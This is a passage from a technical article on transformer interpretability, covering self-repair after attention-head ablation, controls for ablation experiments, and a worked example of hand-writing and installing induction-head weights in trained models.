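Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ_r reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Many components with a negative slope work against the verdict in the intact model, but less strongly as the signal weakens. They therefore appear to compensate after an ablation, although their response to the signal follows the same line as before.

Layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in these experiments. That may not contradict the earlier 30%, because swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream. The evidence for the straight line comes mainly from one task with one-word answers, though seven of the ten heads the researchers could test in GPT-2 small's name circuit also followed it.

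This framework also shows why setting an activation to zero has unpredictable effects. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. The neutral value is 4, and the normal signal is a difference of 1 in either direction. Setting the activation to 0 puts it 4 below neutral, which makes the signal for "false" four times its normal strength instead of removing it.

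Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much damage such responses can hide. When GPT-2 small chooses between two names, the right one leads by 2.57 logits, and three heads directly contribute 2.52 of that. Zeroing all three lowers the lead only to 2.29. The combined contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. That of the other 133 heads rises slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39, so much of the repair comes from heads reducing the right name's lead less than before, much as Ahmad and colleagues would predict.

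Weaker suppression by other heads may not fully explain how a model compensates for a removed head. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, one at a time from Pythia-410M. The backup heads' contribution grew, while other heads' suppression of copied tokens fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not reproduce this growth, so the backup heads apparently react to changes that reach them through other components.

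To find backups, Gong and colleagues score every remaining head u by how much more it matters once the main heads are gone:

growth(u) = effect of removing u without the main heads − effect of removing u in the intact model

Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one graphics card. The method's top eight heads for the name task included only four of the eight documented backups. Holding the method's eight at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't compensate, reduced performance by 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the documented eight. The documented list is therefore probably incomplete.

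It is less clear whether induction circuits have backups. Rushing and Nanda had the anecdotal impression that previous-token and induction heads don't undergo self-repair. Gong and colleagues tested induction circuits in eight other models, and in all of them the extra induction heads their method selected completed the circuit better than random heads did.

### Induction heads that share the work

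Removing one head from a group can also have little visible effect even when the other heads don't change their behavior. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on a small matching task in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* The model saw two labeled images, then a third from one of the same two classes, and had to give the matching label. All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree.

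The intact model was 99.99% accurate. Removing Head 3, the strongest of the eight second-layer heads, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any one of the other seven barely changed it. The researchers then kept one second-layer head at a time and removed the rest. Yet Head 3 alone reached 98%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels, and some of the other heads also did well alone. The other seven heads together did about as well as Head 3 alone.

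This result reflects redundancy rather than self-repair. Heads in the same layer all read the same input, so none of the seven could respond to the loss of the eighth. They were already doing the job, but their contributions were hidden because accuracy was already near 100%. The first layer was also redundant, with three previous-token heads, each of which alone could bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. A researcher would have to remove all three before testing a rebuilt one.

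Larger models may have more of this overlap. Ablating the heads that Rivière and Trott targeted had an effect about 30 times smaller in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-14M. They suggest that heads in the larger model, which has 16 times as many, may overlap in function.

Keeping one head and removing the rest is useful before a rebuild because it shows what a single head in that place can achieve. Singh and colleagues also trained versions of their model with only one second-layer head active. Every version learned the task, though more slowly, so one well-written head could be enough in that model.

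### When the gap is too small to score

The recovery fraction divides by the loss gap that ablation causes, so it is unstable when the gap is small. If the measured loss of the repaired model is off by 0.005, the fraction shifts by 0.025 when the gap is 0.2, but by 0.5 when the gap is 0.01. Errors in measuring the gap add to the instability. Measuring all losses on the same tokens removes much of the noise, but it is still sensible to set a minimum gap in advance and report the raw losses next to the fraction.

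Backups distort the result even without noise. Once a replacement writes what the original head wrote, the components that had compensated return to their normal behaviour. In the name task, a perfect replacement for the three main heads would directly contribute 2.52 logits, but the model's lead would rise by only 0.28. To measure the replacement's contribution, the researcher may have to remove the backups B along with the main heads S, and leave them out in every condition:

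recovery without backups = (loss without S and B − loss with S rebuilt, without B) / (loss without S and B − loss with S intact, without B)

The reference here is the model without its backups. If the reference were the intact model, even a perfect rebuild of S could score below one, because B would still be missing. Removing B also takes the model further from normal operation, and backup heads have other functions. Rushing and Nanda note that the backups in the name task also copy names in more general text. Recovery is therefore worth reporting both with and without the backups.

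### Controls for the ablation

The basic control, which Xu used, is to remove random heads from the same layers. Crosbie and Shutova used the same control in Llama-3-8B, where they mean-ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. In one task, the model saw ten labelled examples and then had to tell repeating letter sequences from random ones, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

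| Heads affected | Accuracy, intact | Without induction heads | Without random heads | Induction attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 65.3% |
| 3% | 91.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 58.7% |

For the last column, the researchers left the induction heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier. That alone caused more than four-fifths of the damage in both rows, so most of what the heads contributed to this task depended on the induction pattern. This is good evidence for the attention half of a specification before anyone writes new weights.

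The researcher needs many random draws, as Xu's unstable controls showed, and should report their spread. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced the GSM8K score by 6.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8.

Some studies compare the chosen heads with heads that matter for an unrelated task, which can be misleading. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed a group of heads that had become active during reasoning training in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. When they instead zeroed heads identified using trivia questions, the model scored zero on the AIME and three other tests, presumably because those heads were necessary for almost everything it did. In the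 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing either group raised the AIME score.

Removing the same heads and testing the model on a different task is safer. Removing the five heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by about 40% but lowered its score on a measure of general ability by only 1.0%, so their effect was fairly specific.

Loss on ordinary text shows what else the heads were doing, but the average doesn't show which tokens were harmed. If induction helps on 2% of tokens and losing it raises the loss by 1.0 on each of them, the average rises by only 0.02. An increase of 0.02 on every token would produce the same average. The researcher should therefore report the loss separately for tokens where the heads help according to the specification and for all other tokens.

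Gong and colleagues instead used KL divergence to measure how far the model's output probabilities moved on unrelated text. This can reveal changes that leave the loss the same. Removing the three main name heads and the eight documented backups gave a divergence of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for removing the three main heads and random heads instead of the backups. If removing the chosen heads also does clear damage where the specification predicts none, the specification probably omits part of what they do, and weights written from it are unlikely to restore that part.

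## Writing the weights of a replacement head: a worked example

The toy model in this example has two heads and five tokens, so every number can be traced from the input to the loss. It implements the standard induction circuit, and all of its weights are written by hand. A sharp version of the model represents the trained original, and a blurrier version represents an imperfect rebuild.

### The residual stream

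The vocabulary is A, B, C, D and BOS, the start token. The model has two layers with one attention head each, and no MLPs or layer normalisation. Its input is BOS A B C D A, at positions 0 to 5, and it should predict B, because B followed the earlier A.

Its residual stream has 21 numbers in four blocks:

| Block | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 5 | 1 in the slot for the current token, 0 elsewhere |
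| Position | 6 | 1 in the slot for the current position, 0 elsewhere |
| Previous token | 5 | Zeros, until the previous-token head writes here |
| Output | 5 | Zeros, until the induction head writes here |

The embedding fills the token and position blocks with one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The dot product of two token vectors tests whether the tokens match, since it is 1 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones. The unembedding reads the five logits from the output block.

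### The previous-token head

Write p_i for the one-hot vector of position i. The head needs a matrix S that turns p_i into p_(i−1):

```
S =  0 1 0 0 0 0
     0 0 1 0 0 0
     0 0 0 1 0 0
     0 0 0 0 1 0
     0 0 0 0 0 1
     0 0 0 0 0 0
```

With the blocks in the order token, position, previous token, output, and I for an identity matrix, the four weight matrices are:

W_Q = [0, bS, 0, 0]

W_K = [0, I, 0, 0]

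W_V = [I, 0, 0, 0]

W_O = [0, 0, I, 0]ᵀ

The query at position i is b times p_(i−1), and the key at position j is p_j. Their dot product is therefore b when j = i−1 and 0 otherwise. The head's sharpness, b, sets how strongly its attention concentrates on position i−1. The value matrix reads the token block, and the output matrix writes the result into the previous-token block.

Both heads have d_head = 6. The token block has only five numbers, so matrices that read or write tokens have one spare row or column of zeros. The sharpness b already includes the usual division by √d_head, so in code that applies the division, b = 5 requires entries of 5 × √6, or about 12.2, in W_Q.

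### The induction head

W_Q = [bI, 0, 0, 0]

W_K = [0, 0, I, 0]

W_V = [I, 0, 0, 0]

W_O = [0, 0, 0, 10I]ᵀ

This head compares the current token with the contents of the previous-token block at every position so far. The attention score is b for a perfect match and 0 for no match. The value matrix reads the token at the attended position, and the output matrix multiplies that token's one-hot vector by 10 and writes it to the output block, where it becomes a logit.

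The two QK products and the two OV products are 21-by-21 matrices with five non-zero entries each, for a total of 20 across the circuit.

### Running the model

Take b = 5 for both heads. At position 2, where the token is B, the previous-token head can attend to BOS, A and B, with scores of 0, 5 and 0. Its attention on A is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 2) = 148.41 / 150.41 ≈ 0.987

At position i, the previous token has a score of b and the other i positions have a score of 0, so the attention on the previous token is e^b / (e^b + i). The rest is split evenly among the other positions. The previous-token block at B therefore holds 0.987 of an A, along with small amounts of BOS and B.

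At the final position, the current token is A. The induction head's score for each position is 5 times the amount of A in that position's previous-token block:

| Position | Token | Amount of A in previous-token block | Score | exp(score) | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BOS | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| 1 | A | 0.007 | 0.033 | 1.03 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | 0.987 | 4.934 | 138.87 | 0.964 |
| 3 | C | 0.007 | 0.033 | 1.03 | 0.007 |
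| 4 | D | 0.007 | 0.033 | 1.03 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A | 0.013 | 0.065 | 1.07 | 0.007 |

The exponentials add up to 144.04, and 138.87 / 144.04 ≈ 0.964. Multiplying by 10 gives a logit of 9.64 for B. A occurs at two positions, which together give it 0.15, and the other three tokens get about 0.07 each. The loss is

loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(logit_k − logit_B)), over the four wrong tokens k

which comes to about 0.0003.

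### Removing one head or both

Setting the induction head's W_O to zero leaves the output block empty. All five logits are then 0, each token gets a probability of 1/5, and the loss is ln 5, or about 1.609. Removing the previous-token head has a different effect:

| Previous-token head | Induction head | Loss | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place | In place | 0.0003 | B |
| In place | Removed | 1.609 | None (all equal) |
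| Removed | In place | 2.229 | A |
| Removed | Removed | 1.609 | None (all equal) |

Without the previous-token head, the induction head matches nothing, so it attends equally to all six positions. A is at two of them, so its logit is 3.33 and each other token's is 1.67. The loss on B is ln(4 + e^1.67) ≈ 2.229, which is higher than the loss with no heads.

If a researcher removes both heads and then installs only a flawless induction head, the recovery fraction is (1.609 − 2.229) / (1.609 − 0.0003), or about −39%. Installing only a flawless previous-token head gives 0%, and installing both gives 100%. Testing the two replacements separately from this starting point would suggest that one does nothing and the other does harm. The researcher should either install them together or test each one beside the trained version of its partner.

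### A rebuild that is too soft

Now suppose the researcher has the right algorithm but sets b to 2 in both heads. Since e² is only 7.39, the previous-token head's attention from B to A falls to 7.39 / 9.39 ≈ 0.787. More of its attention leaks to the wrong positions, and the induction head then works from this blurred record:

| Position | Token | Amount of A in previous-token block | Score | exp(score) | Attention |
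|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BOS | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.092 |
| 1 | A | 0.119 | 0.238 | 1.27 | 0.117 |
| 2 | B | 0.787 | 1.574 | 4.83 | 0.444 |
| 3 | C | 0.096 | 0.193 | 1.21 | 0.111 |
| 4 | D | 0.088 | 0.176 | 1.19 | 0.110 |
| 5 | A | 0.161 | 0.323 | 1.38 | 0.127 |

The exponentials add up to 10.88, so the attention on B is 4.83 / 10.88 ≈ 0.444. The logits are 4.44 for B, 2.44 for A, 1.11 for C, 1.10 for D and 0.92 for BOS. The four wrong tokens contribute 0.135 + 0.036 + 0.035 + 0.030 ≈ 0.237 to the sum inside the logarithm, so

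loss = ln(1.237) ≈ 0.212

recovery fraction = (1.609 − 0.212) / (1.609 − 0.0003) ≈ 0.87

The rebuild recovers 87% of the lost performance. B is still the top prediction, with a probability of 81%, so accuracy alone would not reveal the fault.

Softening one head at a time shows where the loss comes from:

| b, previous-token head | b, induction head | Induction head's attention on B | Loss | Recovery |
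|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.964 | 0.0003 | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.861 | 0.0010 | 99.95% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.587 | 0.034 | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.444 | 0.212 | 87% |

A soft previous-token head alone barely lowers the score, because a sharp induction head can still pick out the position with by far the most A. Together, the two faults lower the score by about six times the sum of their separate reductions. A researcher who tested each replacement with its intact partner would see two near-perfect scores and might not expect the pair to score 87%.

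The output scale can also hide a fault in the attention. Raising it from 10 to 20 doubles every gap between logits, which cuts the loss of the soft rebuild to 0.022 and raises recovery to 99%. The induction head still puts only 0.444 of its attention on B. A researcher who tunes the output scale until the loss looks right should therefore also compare the attention patterns.

### How sharp a head should be

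Even b = 5 is sharp enough only because the text is short. If one position has a score of b and n others have a score of 0, giving the target a share p of the attention takes

b = ln(n · p / (1 − p))

An attention share of 0.99 requires b to be 6.2 with five other positions, 10.1 with 255, and 12.9 with 3,999. If b were fixed at 5, the previous-token head would put only half its attention on the previous token by position 148.

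Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this happens to softmax attention in general. If the scores stay within a fixed range, the attention on any single position must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as the text length n grows. They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in two of Google's Gemma models, on a file of about 4,000 tokens. Across heads, the gap averaged 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model, with a maximum of 14.78, and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter model, with a maximum of 32.74.

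With a spread of 5.69, a head could put at most about 7% of its attention on one token out of 4,000, while a spread of 14.78 would allow more than 99%. A hand-written head meant to find one token in a long text therefore has to be much sharper than the average trained head, though it probably doesn't need to be sharper than the sharpest ones. This takes large weights, because the largest singular values of W_Q and W_K, together with the lengths of their input vectors, limit the spread.

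The previous-token head can avoid part of the problem if its scores keep falling with distance from the target. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) shows that if scores drop by at least γ with every step away from the target, the head's output differs from that of a perfectly sharp head by at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value, however long the text is. With a drop of 5 per step, the toy head would keep at least 0.986 of its attention on the previous token at any length. However, the range of scores grows with the length of the text, so either the position vectors have to grow too or the scores need a multiplier that depends on length.

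Distance helps the induction head less, because its target could be anywhere. If A occurred several times, each time followed by a different token, the toy head would divide its attention almost evenly among those tokens. To make it choose the most recent one, the writer can add a small bonus that increases with position. Under one rule from Yang and colleagues, each position scores γ more than the one before it and a match adds 2γn, where n is the length of the text. With γ = 5 and 256 tokens, a match would add 2,560, far outside the range measured in Gemma. If a trained head seems to prefer recent copies, specifying a mild preference may be more realistic than specifying an exact rule.

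More sharpness isn't always better either. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) gives every weight of a similar circuit for random sequences in which the last two tokens determine the probabilities of the next. The first layer has two heads, which copy the tokens one and two places back. The second layer's single head adds β₁ to a position's score if the most recent token matches and β₂ if the older one does.

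With both set to 100, the head attended only to places where both tokens matched, which are rare in a short sequence, so it predicted poorly. With a softer setting, the head also used partial matches, and its predictions came close to the best possible when the researchers adjusted the setting to the length of the text. Their formula gives a β of about 2.0 for 64 tokens and a vocabulary of five, so the value that was too soft for the toy task would be about right for a text of that length and vocabulary.

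In a harder version of the task, the circuit did as well as fully trained transformers with β₁ and β₂ as its only trainable numbers. The fully trained models showed the same two-stage attention pattern. This is good evidence that a hand-written induction circuit can match a trained one, at least on artificial sequences. It also suggests setting the sharpness in a rebuild from the attention measured in the original head, rather than making it as high as possible.

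### The first position

A common mistake is to leave out BOS. The text is then A B C D A, at positions 0 to 4. The previous-token head should attend one position back, but position 0 has nothing before it, so position 0 attends to itself and the head records A as its own previous token.

When the induction head later looks for positions that follow an A, it finds two: B, which really does, and the first A, which doesn't. With b = 5, their scores are

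first A: 5 × 1 = 5, and exp(5) = 148.41

B: 5 × 0.9933 = 4.967, and exp(4.967) = 143.53

The other three positions add 3.14, for a total of 295.08. The first A gets 0.503 of the attention and B gets 0.486. The model now predicts A with a probability of 54% and B with 45%, and its loss is 0.81. Sharper heads would barely help, because as b grows the two positions approach a tie and the loss only falls to about 0.70.

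With BOS in place, position 0 records BOS as its own previous token. This is harmless because BOS never occurs again, so no later query matches it. D'Angelo and colleagues have the same problem in their version without BOS, where the copying heads have too little earlier text to attend to at the first positions. They solve it by giving those positions a large negative score in the second layer.

The error appears only when the current token matches the first token, so a researcher who tests a few hand-picked prompts could easily miss it. In a rebuild, it would look like a partial success, with about half the gap closed, and the researcher might wrongly blame the algorithm.

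### When there is nothing to find

The toy head also has a fault at position 3 that the final prediction doesn't show. The current token there is C, which hasn't occurred before, and the correct next token is D. The induction head finds no match, so it spreads its attention almost evenly over BOS, A, B and C. This gives each of them a logit of about 2.5 and leaves D at 0. The loss is 3.91, compared with 1.61 without the head.

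The toy head lacks the default target that its specification calls for. It can use BOS, with two changes to its weights:

- Give BOS a score of b/2 for every query. The spare row of the query matrix can hold b/2 in all five token slots, which makes the sixth entry of every query b/2. The spare row of the key matrix holds a 1 in the BOS slot.
- Remove BOS from the value matrix, so that the head writes nothing when it attends there.

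A real match still scores about b, which is above BOS, while a non-match scores about 0, which is below it. With b = 5, the margin is too narrow. The loss at position 3 improves from 3.91 to 2.06, but at the final position BOS draws attention away from B, whose share falls from 0.964 to 0.895. With b = 10 in both heads, the loss at position 3 is 1.65 and B's share is 0.993. The default needs a higher sharpness than the match alone did because the scores for a match, BOS and a non-match now have to stay well apart.

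### Transformers written by hand

Researchers and hobbyists have written small transformers like this before, usually to understand how they work. Theia Vogel's *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes one with one layer, one head and an eight-number residual stream that continues the sequence aabaabaab. The head divides its attention equally between the last two tokens, with a value of 1 for each "a" and −1 for each "b". Two "a"s average to 1, so the model predicts "b", and one of each averages to 0, so it predicts "a". The model got all 27 test predictions right.

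Two of Vogel's choices are relevant to a rebuild. Vogel uses an output scale of 1,024 because the unembedding reads the same slots that hold the current token, so that token adds to its own logit and the head's output has to outweigh it. If the toy model shared its slots in this way, its loss with no heads would be ln(4 + e), or 1.90, instead of 1.61. Vogel also removed layer normalisation, which had been turning ones and zeros into numbers like 1.73 and −0.58. Anyone replacing a head in a trained model has to keep the existing normalisation.

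In a set of exercises from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, readers write the weights of an induction circuit in two ways. The first uses a previous-token head, as the toy model does. In the second, the early head finds the earlier copy of the current token and copies its position, and the later head attends to the position right after it. Both circuits predict B after BOS A B C D A, so the prediction alone isn't enough to tell which one a model uses. The second circuit doesn't work in models whose position encoding, such as rotary, doesn't make position available to the value matrix.

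The exercises also replace the one-hot position block, which would need a slot for every position, with sine and cosine pairs. Each pair is a point on a circle, so moving back one position is a rotation, and the scores depend on the angle between positions. If the angle changes by one radian per token, the previous token's score exceeds its neighbours' by only 1 − cos(1) ≈ 0.46 before scaling, so the query has to be about 11 times larger to give a gap of 5. The angle also nearly repeats every six or so tokens, so the head needs several pairs that rotate at different speeds.

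The separate previous-token block is also only a convenience. In the *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) version of the circuit, the previous-token head multiplies the token's embedding by another matrix before adding it to the stream, and the induction head reads that altered copy. A trained model has no labelled blocks, so whoever edits the weights has to find the directions from which a head could read such a copy.

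### Compiling programs into weights

Writing matrices entry by entry becomes slow and error-prone for longer algorithms. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a programming language, RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Its "select" operation marks which positions each position attends to, and "aggregate" averages the values found there. The toy circuit takes two lines:

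```
previous  = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
predicted = aggregate(select(previous, tokens, ==), tokens)
```

This is close to the form a specification should take, because it defines exactly what each head compares and copies. It leaves out how sharply the head attends, since a RASP selector either includes a position or doesn't. It also hides the first-position error, because RASP returns a default value when a selector marks nothing, which softmax attention can't do.

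Weiss and colleagues trained transformers with the number of layers and heads that their programs called for, and left compiling the programs into weights out of scope. On seven of eight tasks, the best of four trained models reached at least 99.5% accuracy. But the models didn't always use the program's algorithm. One that reversed its input had the expected attention pattern in its second layer but computed the length of the text differently. Models trained to sort used one layer fewer than the program needed, apparently by counting how often each token occurred.

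Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, the compiler that RASP lacked. Tracr turns a RASP program into a graph of operations, works out every value each variable can take, and converts each operation into an attention head or an MLP. It then assigns the heads and MLPs to layers and factors the QK and OV products into the usual query, key, value and output matrices. Each variable has its own block of the residual stream, as in the toy model. The compiled models have no layer normalisation.

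Tracr deals with both of the toy model's faults. It requires a BOS token, which gets the same half-strength score as the default above, so a head attends to it when its selector marks nothing else. Tracr also multiplies all scores by 100, so a match scores 100, BOS 50 and everything else 0. This makes leakage negligible for any practical length of text. But the compiled head is an all-or-nothing version of the algorithm, which may be a poor copy of a trained head that spreads its attention.

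The compiler's limits also show which specifications fit into a single head. A single head can implement a rule that requires two conditions at once because their scores add up, so a position gets a score of 2b if it meets both and b if it meets only one. This is a problem for a rule that accepts either condition, because positions that meet both would get e^b times as much attention as those that meet one, or 148 times as much at b = 5. Lindner and colleagues proved that, outside some special cases, no choice of QK weights gives equal attention to all the positions that satisfy such an "or". A specification with an "or" may therefore need a second head, or an MLP that combines the conditions beforehand.

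They also found that even limited training changed how a compiled model carried out its program. They compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions by training a single projection matrix, with all the other weights frozen. A compressed model that sorted numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original, where 1 would mean the same direction. It appeared to store each number's target position as a single quantity instead of a one-hot vector.

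Tracr produces whole models. Lindner and colleagues suggest adapting it to compile only part of a model, which could then replace the corresponding part of a trained model. The algorithm would stay the same, but the compiler could no longer choose the layout of the residual stream.

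## Fitting hand-written weights into a trained model

The toy circuit's matrices depend on a residual stream with labelled slots, which a trained model doesn't have. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so the token vectors have to overlap. Positional information and the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs share the same dimensions. The toy's query matrix would read the first few coordinates of this stream, which have no particular meaning, so the researcher first has to find meaningful directions.

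### Estimating the directions

An induction head reads the current token in its queries and the previous token in its keys. To estimate both, the researcher runs the model on a large sample of text, records the head's input x̂ (the residual stream after layer normalisation), and averages it by token:

a_t = average of x̂_i where token i is t, minus the overall average

c_t = average of x̂_j where token j−1 is t, minus the overall average

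Correlations between neighboring tokens can easily contaminate the second average. " New" often comes before " York", so the c vector for " New" contains much of " York", and a head built from it would attend to the " York" in "Duke of York". Using text made of random tokens removes this correlation. Another remedy is to average only the previous-token head's output, separating it from the rest of the stream as Franco and colleagues do.

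Because the vectors overlap, a dot product with a_t also picks up other tokens. The usual correction multiplies by the inverse of the covariance matrix C of x̂, with a small λ to keep the inverse stable:

r_t = (C + λI)⁻¹ a_t

p_t = (C + λI)⁻¹ c_t

The head's output also has to go where later layers read. For a head that acts directly on the prediction, the write direction w_t is the unembedding row u_t minus the average row. A previous-token head has to write whatever the induction head's keys respond to when the current token is t, which is

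w_t = W_QK(induction)ᵀ a_t

A researcher who is rebuilding both heads could pick any little-used direction and have the first head write to it and the second read from it. This is easier, but every other component that read the original first head's output no longer receives that signal.

### From directions to weights

The desired QK product is a sum of pairs, each with one query direction and one key direction. The OV product is a similar sum:

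M = s Σ_t r_t p_tᵀ

N = g Σ_t w_t r_tᵀ

The score x̂_iᵀ M x̂_j is high when the stream at i contains token t and the stream at j records t as the previous token. N raises the logit of the token at the attended position. The default target from the toy model is one more pair in M. The query side of this pair is a direction that is nearly constant across tokens (or a query bias), and the key side is the first token.

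Singular value decomposition (SVD) then splits each product into factors of the right shape. It writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions and Σ lists their strengths in descending order. Keeping the k = d_head strongest gives

√d_head · M ≈ U_k Σ_k V_kᵀ, so W_Q = Σ_k^½ U_kᵀ and W_K = Σ_k^½ V_kᵀ

N ≈ U′_k Σ′_k V′_kᵀ, so W_O = U′_k Σ′_k^½ and W_V = Σ′_k^½ V′_kᵀ

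The factor √d_head cancels the division by √d_head in the attention formula. No rank-k matrix is closer to the target in total squared error than the truncated SVD, but that error counts every direction equally, even those in which the residual stream hardly varies. Truncating the SVD of C^½ M C^½ instead, then multiplying by C^−½ on both sides, weights the error by the inputs the head receives.

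That leaves the two scales, which the researcher sets from the original head's recorded behaviour:

s = original score gap between matches and non-matches / the new head's gap with s = 1

g = average of (old output · new output) / average of |new output|², with g = 1 in the new output

Old biases are easy to forget, and any that stay in place will interact with the new matrices.

A good first test is to factor the product of the trained head's own weight matrices and put the factors back into the model, which should leave its output unchanged. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) did this with the value and output matrices of Meta's OPT-1.3B and recomputed the value biases to match. Next-token accuracy went from 70.457% to 70.456% on code and from 51.328% to 51.331% on general text.

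### How many tokens one head can tell apart

However many pairs go into M, the installed product has rank at most d_head. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) gives the same bound for the full table of scores between all pairs of vocabulary tokens. If an exact-match rule made M equally strong in all 768 directions, the best rank-64 version would keep only a twelfth of its squared Frobenius norm and drop the other 704 directions. The choice of which 64 directions to keep would be arbitrary. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026) shows that when a head compares points on a sphere, the best head can treat all orientations alike only if its dimension is a perfect square, such as 1, 4 or 9.

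A random projection spreads the error more evenly. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) analyses a head that gives each item a random signature of d_head entries, each +1 or −1. A signature's dot product with itself is d_head, while the dot product of two different signatures typically has a magnitude of about √d_head. With 64 dimensions, these values are 64 and 8, so unrelated tokens typically overlap about 1/8 as much as a token does with itself.

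A random overlap of 1/8 is tolerable. A score of 10.1 gives a match 0.99 of the attention if the 255 other positions all score exactly 0. If their scores instead vary around 0 with a standard deviation of an eighth of 10.1, the average of exp(score) rises from 1 to about 2.2, and the match's share falls to 0.98. With 3,999 other positions and a score of 12.9, it falls from 0.99 to 0.96. Real tokens are a bigger problem than random ones, because " Ralph" and " ralph" probably have similar vectors, and a linear map into 64 dimensions will often confuse them.

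Matching a token with itself is also an unusually easy rule, since one projection can serve for both queries and keys. An arbitrary table, such as countries and their capitals, needs more dimensions. Adler proves that the total key dimension for storing arbitrary pairs must grow roughly as the number of pairs divided by the width of the stream, times a logarithm. For 50,000 pairs and a width of 768, the ratio is 65 before multiplying by the logarithm and an unknown constant. Adler also finds that several small heads store more pairs than one large head with the same total dimension, because there is less interference in each, so a specification that took four trained heads may not fit into one.

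### Layer normalisation

Recording x̂ after normalisation accounts for the average rescaling but not its variation. If the residual stream at the matching position has twice its usual norm, normalisation halves the previous-token head's contribution, and the score falls from 10.1 to about 5.1. With 255 other positions, the match then gets 0.38 of the attention instead of 0.99. The researcher should therefore check scores across many positions and texts instead of relying on their average.

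The output passes through another normalisation before the unembedding. If that step divides the residual stream by 20, a write that should raise a logit by 2 must contribute 40 before the division. The write also increases the stream's norm, so the normalisation slightly shrinks everything else in the stream.

### Rotary positions

Rotary encoding, which Llama, Pythia and most recent models use, groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to position. The score then depends on the offset δ = i − j:

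score_ij = x̂_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_δ W_K x̂_j / √d_head

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* that installing a single fixed QK product would bypass the rotary step and the model's usual way of storing keys. With rotary encoding, mixing the coordinates of W_Q and undoing the mixture in W_K generally changes the attention scores, which it would not do otherwise. Testing the method by factoring the old product and reinstalling it therefore works for OV but can fail for QK.

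In a 64-dimensional head with the usual rotary embedding settings, the fastest pair of coordinates rotates by one radian per token and the slowest by about 0.00013. A content match should score about the same at any distance, so it belongs in the slow pairs. But only the five slowest pairs keep at least 90% of their score over 1,000 tokens. That leaves ten dimensions, in which random signatures overlap by nearly a third. Plain SVD doesn't account for rotation speed, so it could put the strongest direction in the fastest pair. This is less of a problem in Pythia, which rotates only a quarter of each head's coordinates.

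A previous-token head uses the rotation. It needs a query and a key that are nearly the same for every token, with the key turned by one token's angle in each pair. If θ_k is the angle for pair k and m_k its strength, the score is proportional to

Σ_k m_k cos((δ − 1)θ_k)

which peaks at δ = 1. With equal strengths, the four fastest pairs supply about 90% of the gap between the previous token and its neighbours.

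For rules that mix content and position, the researcher can search for the W_Q and W_K that come closest to the target over all offsets together. Shihab and colleagues tested this kind of search in four models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their target was a deletion, the removal of the strongest 1% of directions in each QK product. Editing the two matrices separately put 44% to 52% of the resulting change, by squared size, in the intended directions, while the joint search put 72% to 79% there. These figures describe where the change pointed and not how much of the target it reproduced. Separate editing does worse partly because changes to both matrices multiply:

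change in product = ΔW_Qᵀ R_δ W_K + W_Qᵀ R_δ ΔW_K + ΔW_Qᵀ R_δ ΔW_K

The last term is absent when only one matrix changes, so testing the two edits one at a time can't reveal it.

### Keys and values that heads share

In Llama 3 8B, each key matrix and each value matrix serves four heads, so it is safest to leave the shared matrices unchanged. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with fixed ones. In Qwen models, which also share keys and values across heads, they dropped the replaced heads' query matrices but had to keep the keys and values for the other heads in the group.

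Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, give a formula for putting a whole QK edit into the query weights. For a complete replacement it becomes the first line below, and the same reasoning gives the output matrix when the values are fixed:

W_Q = (W_K W_Kᵀ + λI)⁻¹ W_K Mᵀ

W_O = N W_Vᵀ (W_V W_Vᵀ + λI)⁻¹

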